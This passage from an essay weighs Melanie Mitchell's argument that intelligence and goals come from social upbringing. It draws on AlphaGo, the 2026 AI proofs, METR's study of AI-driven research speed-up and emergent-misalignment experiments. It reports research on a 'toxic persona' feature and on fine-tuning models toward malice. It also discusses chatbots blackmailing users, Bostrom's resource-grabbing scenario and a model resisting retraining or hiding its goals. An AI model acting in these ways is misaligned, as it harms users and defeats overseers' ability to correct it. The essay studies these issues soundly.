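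Yudkowsky cites the board game Go as evidence that another arrangement can work. Human masters learn Go from stronger players and records of earlier games. DeepMind's first AlphaGo also started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no human games to learn from, but became far stronger than any human after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the more general problems that people solve. He adds that human civilization also developed without an outside teacher.

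AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass a culture without inheriting one. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can simulate it perfectly, so a program can play a huge number of games and learn from each result. Nobody can simulate a marriage or a peace negotiation that way. And civilization "taught itself" through millions of people who talked, traded and copied one another, which is Mitchell's point. Müller and Cannon add that a game program has no information about anything beyond its board, not even what the pieces look like.

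Yudkowsky also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online, as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently. The match is fair evidence about group decision-making, but it doesn't show that individual intelligence develops in isolation, because Kasparov had learned chess from other people.

Katja Grace, whom Mitchell quotes, makes a more moderate version of Chollet's argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference lies in what each inherits from other people. A machine slightly cleverer than a person therefore shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society, just as one brilliant physicist couldn't have completed the Manhattan Project in an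 afternoon. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge, but it might still lack what people learn by living together, and it would depend on the rights and positions that people allowed it. These points make a sudden takeover by a lone machine less likely, but they have no bearing on what goals the machine would have.

### Would a social upbringing make a machine kind?

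Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that even if Mitchell is right that a machine must grow up among others, it might not come to care about them. Kindness helped human ancestors win allies, but a machine could win them through a reputation for keeping promises or by having a mind that others can inspect. Human kindness also depends on details such as how long patience lasts and what counts as cheating. If these details were different in a machine, people might not recognize the result as kindness.

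Empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain as well. If people understand others using the same machinery they use to understand themselves, imagining someone's pain could easily become painful. A machine might predict pain accurately by quite different means and feel nothing. Even a machine that became kind might not stay kind. It could notice that it helps people it can see and neglects those it can't, and remove the inconsistency by ceasing to help anyone.

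Defenders made these conjectures about minds that nobody had built at the time, and the one about empathy rests on an unproven theory of the human brain. The conjectures are enough to show that a social upbringing doesn't guarantee kindness, but not that kindness is unlikely.

Grace doubts that small differences from human values would be disastrous. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves it out. Similarly, someone listing human values might forget that people get bored, but a system that learned those values from examples probably wouldn't miss this. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want.

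### Taking over the universe for the sake of a small goal

Mitchell quotes Grace's line that taking over the universe is a laughable step towards almost any human goal. This sounds sensible, since someone who wants to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend that time acquiring mines. Grace explains why a machine might not seek power either. The argument that an AI would seek power works best for an agent that consistently chooses whatever most increases a single measure of success over a long period. No physical system can do that perfectly, because the calculations are too hard. A machine could plan carefully to make a supermarket profitable and never consider seizing the world's resources, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way.

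Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. He thinks a machine without rivals would probably not stop gathering resources early, even though people gather far more than they need largely for social reasons such as status and friends. With advanced technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and once a machine can build a spacecraft that copies itself, reaching distant resources takes roughly as much effort as launching the first one. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the extra resources for defences and for computers to plan with. On this view, the idea of people conquering the universe is laughable because it would take them too much effort.

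The reply is convincing for Bostrom's singleton but much weaker for a machine with powerful rivals. Grace's remark, though, is less comforting than Mitchell makes it sound. People have wiped out many species without planning to rule the planet, often because they wanted the land for something else.

### Goals that nobody can insert

Many people who are alarmed about AI share Mitchell's doubt that anyone could simply insert goals into a generally intelligent machine. Grace sets out the standard case for existential risk before criticizing it, and one premise of that case is that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI any specific goal, so training will probably leave it with goals its makers didn't choose. Armstrong mentions another problem, familiar to programmers, that the builders might install exactly the goals they intended and later discover that they had wanted something else.

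Mitchell expects a machine's goals to come from its social and cultural upbringing. Armstrong, writing about a different theory of how machines' goals would converge, asks why anyone who thinks builders will fail to give machines the goals they intend should expect the resulting goals to fall within a narrower range rather than a wider one. Mitchell would have to answer that the upbringing itself narrows the range, and whether it does depends on how machines learn.

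## What AI systems show about social learning and goals

The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. They have no bodies and had no childhoods, but most of their knowledge came from people. This makes them an imperfect test of both halves of Mitchell's argument. If high ability required a life among people, these systems should fall well short of human experts at hard intellectual work. And if goals have the same source as abilities, systems that got their abilities from human writing should have acquired human concerns too.

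### Two proofs by systems without bodies

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that a solution can develop a singularity, a point where it stops being smooth, in a finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, found the proof in 88 hours.

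On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked it.

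AI systems can evidently do some of the hardest intellectual work people have attempted without a body or an upbringing. But both systems relied on human culture. Alpöge's code builds on Mathlib, a shared library of computer-readable mathematics, and Claude had learned mathematics that people developed over centuries. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, likewise points to the human research that preceded the Navier–Stokes result.

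Alpöge also steered the work. In the announcement, which Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026) quotes, he recalls setting out to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified case, and guiding the search to the right analogous situation. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

All this fits the suggestion by Lupyan and colleagues that a powerful learner could absorb much of a culture by reading. It supports Mitchell's claim that intelligence draws on culture but, at least for mathematics, counts against her stronger claim that a mind has to take part in a society. The use of 10,000 agents doesn't support the stronger claim, even though Mitchell stresses coordination, because the agents were assembled for 88 hours to do one job and did not grow up in a society.

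Mathematics may be a special case, as Go was, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that AI may now be able to solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. The two views are compatible because wedding plans are hard to test. Most of what Mitchell means by understanding other people is also hard to test.

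Williams also recalls that Bostrom used this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to give itself the best chance of success. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis without doing this. That is some evidence about how likely Bostrom's scenario is, because at least one way of building a machine good enough for the job doesn't produce his monomaniac, but it is no evidence about whether the scenario is possible. Claude was working on a task with a mathematician, while Bostrom was writing about a superintelligence that nobody could stop and whose only goal was the proof.

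### Mitchell's jagged machines

Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay published in The Yale Review in June 2026, after OpenAI's first notable mathematical results and before these two proofs. She grants that language, at the scale companies now use to train models, contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, but she thinks it is not enough. People are curious, intervene in the world, and mostly care a great deal about the consequences of what they do. A language model, she writes, has no body, no conception of itself as a self and "no self-generated desires or motivations".

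As evidence that the difference matters, she points to the "jagged" abilities of AI. A model may do brilliantly on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same to a person. She cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but remarks like this made several models do dramatically worse.

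The models that Apple tested are older than those behind the two proofs, so the newest ones may not be misled by a mention of small kiwis. But Mitchell is criticizing the general pattern, and others share her criticism. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Jaggedness is good evidence that these machines don't think as people do, but why they don't is unclear. It could come from the lack of a body, as Mitchell suspects, but it could equally come from the way companies train models or from gaps in the training text. Nobody has yet trained one model with a body and another without, and compared them.

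### A library or a mind

The essay also describes a view of AI that would remove much of the dispute. Some scholars, among them Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, regard large models as cultural and social technologies that, like writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, let people draw on what others have accumulated and coordinate in large numbers. On this view, Alpöge would have used Claude to draw on the work of thousands of other mathematicians, and asking what Claude wants would be like asking what a library wants.

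This comparison helps explain how a machine that never had an upbringing could know so much. It works less well for agents that spend days on a problem, since libraries don't prove theorems. The list also includes bureaucracies, which can pursue goals that none of their staff care about, just as the imagined company with the eccentric founder kept making paper clips. So even if AI is a social technology, it could still be put to a strange purpose and serve it well, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

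Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, took the opposite view in a comment in Nature in early 2026, arguing that artificial general intelligence is already here. Johnson, reporting for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four judged that leading models had reached the first two levels. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes a strong case for the third, though only in mathematics and with a human partner.

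They reject the demand for a body as a prejudice that people apply only to AI. They argue that anyone would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it sent clever messages by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence was undiminished when he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Philosophers who discussed the comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were unimpressed. Will Conner objected that people who think intelligence needs a body mostly mean that it needs feedback from an environment, which Hawking had all his life. Daniel Story pointed out that the four had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so they could hardly complain when critics used a human standard.

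Another reason Hawking is a poor example against Mitchell is that he grew up with a working body and other people around him, and fell ill as a young man. He shows that someone who already has a mind can keep it without moving much. Mitchell's claim is about how a mind is acquired, and Claude is a better example for that question.

The more important disagreement is about goals. Chen and colleagues concede that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", but say that intelligence doesn't require this. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as giving accurate answers whenever anyone asks. In 2022 Mitchell rejected the idea of a superintelligent machine that still waits for people to supply its goals. Chen and colleagues say that a generally intelligent machine that waits for goals already exists, though they don't claim it is superintelligent.

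Mitchell agrees that models have no desires of their own. She can keep her theory by denying that they have general intelligence, which she does because their abilities are jagged, strong in some areas and weak in others. Her theory even predicts something like this, since a machine without drives should have gaps in its intelligence. But this defence gets harder to maintain each time such a machine does something that seemed to need general intelligence. If the gaps close and the machines still have no desires, she will have been wrong about the link between intelligence and goals.

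### "Many decades, if not centuries"

In 2019 Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI, if anyone ever created it, would take "many decades, if not centuries". She also described the best machines of the time as far below humans in all but fairly narrow domains, such as chess and Go. The best machines have not fit that description for some years. Her forecast is harder to judge, because people disagree about what counts as general intelligence. Chen and colleagues would say that it failed within seven years, while Mitchell, judging by her 2026 essay, would say that it hasn't failed yet.

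Mitchell's timeline still looks much too slow. Someone who expected it to take centuries would not have expected machines to be proving famous conjectures by 2026, or serious academics to be arguing in Nature that general intelligence had arrived. Many others also expected slower progress. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

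Mitchell's essay also lists failed predictions, all of them too optimistic about AI. Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. A fair list would now include some predictions that were too pessimistic. None of this affects the orthogonality thesis, which isn't about timing, but it does weaken one reason for not worrying, which is that we would have generations to find out how machines get their goals.

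### AI that helps to build AI

Mitchell doubted that a machine could improve itself quickly, partly because it would lack access to its own workings. By late 2026 there was some evidence from inside the AI company Anthropic, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

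METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If a year of work used to bring one year's progress and now brings two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't easily check the rest because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

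METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong.

The barrier that Mitchell described seems not to matter much here, since the models write code and analyse experiments as a human researcher would. But they do this inside a company, with human colleagues and many computers, so the evidence also counts against the idea she was attacking, that of a single machine becoming superintelligent by itself. Self-improvement has turned out to be fairly quick and rather collaborative, but neither fact shows what goals the resulting machine will have.

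### A lesson in bad code

The second half of Mitchell's argument is about goals, and experiments with fine-tuning are instructive here. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of code examples with deliberate security flaws. They then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe its answers as "stereotypically malicious" in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on one narrow bad habit makes a model's behaviour worse in general.

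*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with controls fine-tuned on secure code, across four model families, to test whether any extra training on code would have this effect. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with several other kinds of data, and in models that had never had safety training. It therefore isn't specific to code, and it can't simply be a matter of safety training, such as GPT-4o's, wearing off.

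The leading explanation is that models learn characters. Predicting the next word of a sermon or a ransom note requires some idea of who is speaking, and a language model is trained on text from a great many speakers. Companies then train it to speak as a helpful assistant. A competent assistant doesn't normally leave security holes in people's software, but a malicious or subversive character might. Training on insecure code therefore pushes the model towards the malicious character, and it takes on that character's other traits too.

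Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this inside the models. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, patterns that correspond to recognizable topics or styles, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the text the model first learned from.

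Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features come from. They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature, and brought the rate in misaligned models down almost to normal by adjusting features. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to those features, and found stories about villains, domination and people using power to do harm.

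Mitchell could cite this as strong support for her view. The models were taught to be malicious only about code, yet they became malicious more broadly, much as she would expect if traits come in bundles that a culture has put together. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn one such narrow lesson equally well and behave better elsewhere. They found no strong example of this. They also found that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly, so what it had already learned affected how it behaved afterward.

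The same experiments also challenge Mitchell's claim that nobody could easily insert goals into an intelligent machine. A modest amount of further training broadly changed how a capable model behaved. Wang and colleagues reversed the change even more easily, restoring good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. If a model's apparent values can change with so little training while it stays about as able as before, that is evidence for Armstrong's version of the thesis, which is about what people could build.

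It is unclear whether these experiments show that an AI could acquire a goal as alien as maximizing paper clips. The villain is a human invention, and his malice and sarcasm are familiar from many novels. So far, the experiments have shifted models within the range of characters found in human culture, which includes dangerous ones but may not include anything truly alien. However, the researchers used data that people would recognize as harmful and were not trying to produce a machine devoted to paper clips. The fact that they did not produce one is little evidence of how hard it would be.

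One of Vetter and colleagues' results complicates the idea that a model is brought up by reading. Fine-tuning a model on the human-written villain stories did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on artificial questions and answers made from the same material did. It seems to matter whether the model reads about a villain or practises answering as one. Practising is a little closer to Mitchell's picture of people forming their goals by taking part in things, although researchers prepare the examples and the model has no influence over them.

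Ordinary models get a milder version of the same treatment. Mitchell explains in The Yale Review that companies employ thousands of people to compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, then train the model further on those choices. One could call this an upbringing, but the people who provide it are following a company's instructions, and a different company could give different ones.

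### Playing a part and wanting something

Giving malicious answers in a test does not mean a model has a malicious final goal. Armstrong's rough test for goals is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from different starting points, and the fine-tuned models do not obviously pass it. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. This looks more like a loosely held bad character than a plan.

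The ease of correcting a model by retraining it supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it might seem. Bostrom's imagined machine would protect its goal from interference. A model whose owners retrain it in a laboratory has no opportunity to do this, so we can't infer from its lack of resistance whether it would resist if it could.

Mitchell notes that exams designed for people rest on hidden assumptions, for instance that the test-taker hasn't memorized a large part of the internet. Asking what someone would do with unlimited power also rests on an assumption, that the answer reflects the respondent's wishes. That is normally true of a person, but a model may only be playing a role that the question invited.

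The same issue arises with the more dramatic reports of chatbots that lie to people or threaten them. Mitchell's last Science column was about this subject, as she announced in *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*. In the Daily Nous discussion, one reader asked whether AIs that had apparently tried to blackmail their users weren't pursuing goals of their own. Another replied that a chatbot turns text into text, and that a chatbot begging for its freedom has only produced the kind of sentence found in its training data. Mitchell says that models have no self-generated desires, which puts her closer to the second reader.

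That may be right about desires, but it offers little reassurance about behaviour. A model that is only playing a blackmailer can still send the blackmail message if it has access to somebody's email. Whether it wanted anything matters a great deal for predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tested. A model playing a part may drop it when the conversation changes, whereas one with a final goal would keep that goal across situations and perhaps conceal it. The two are hard to tell apart in experiments that look only at answers to questions.
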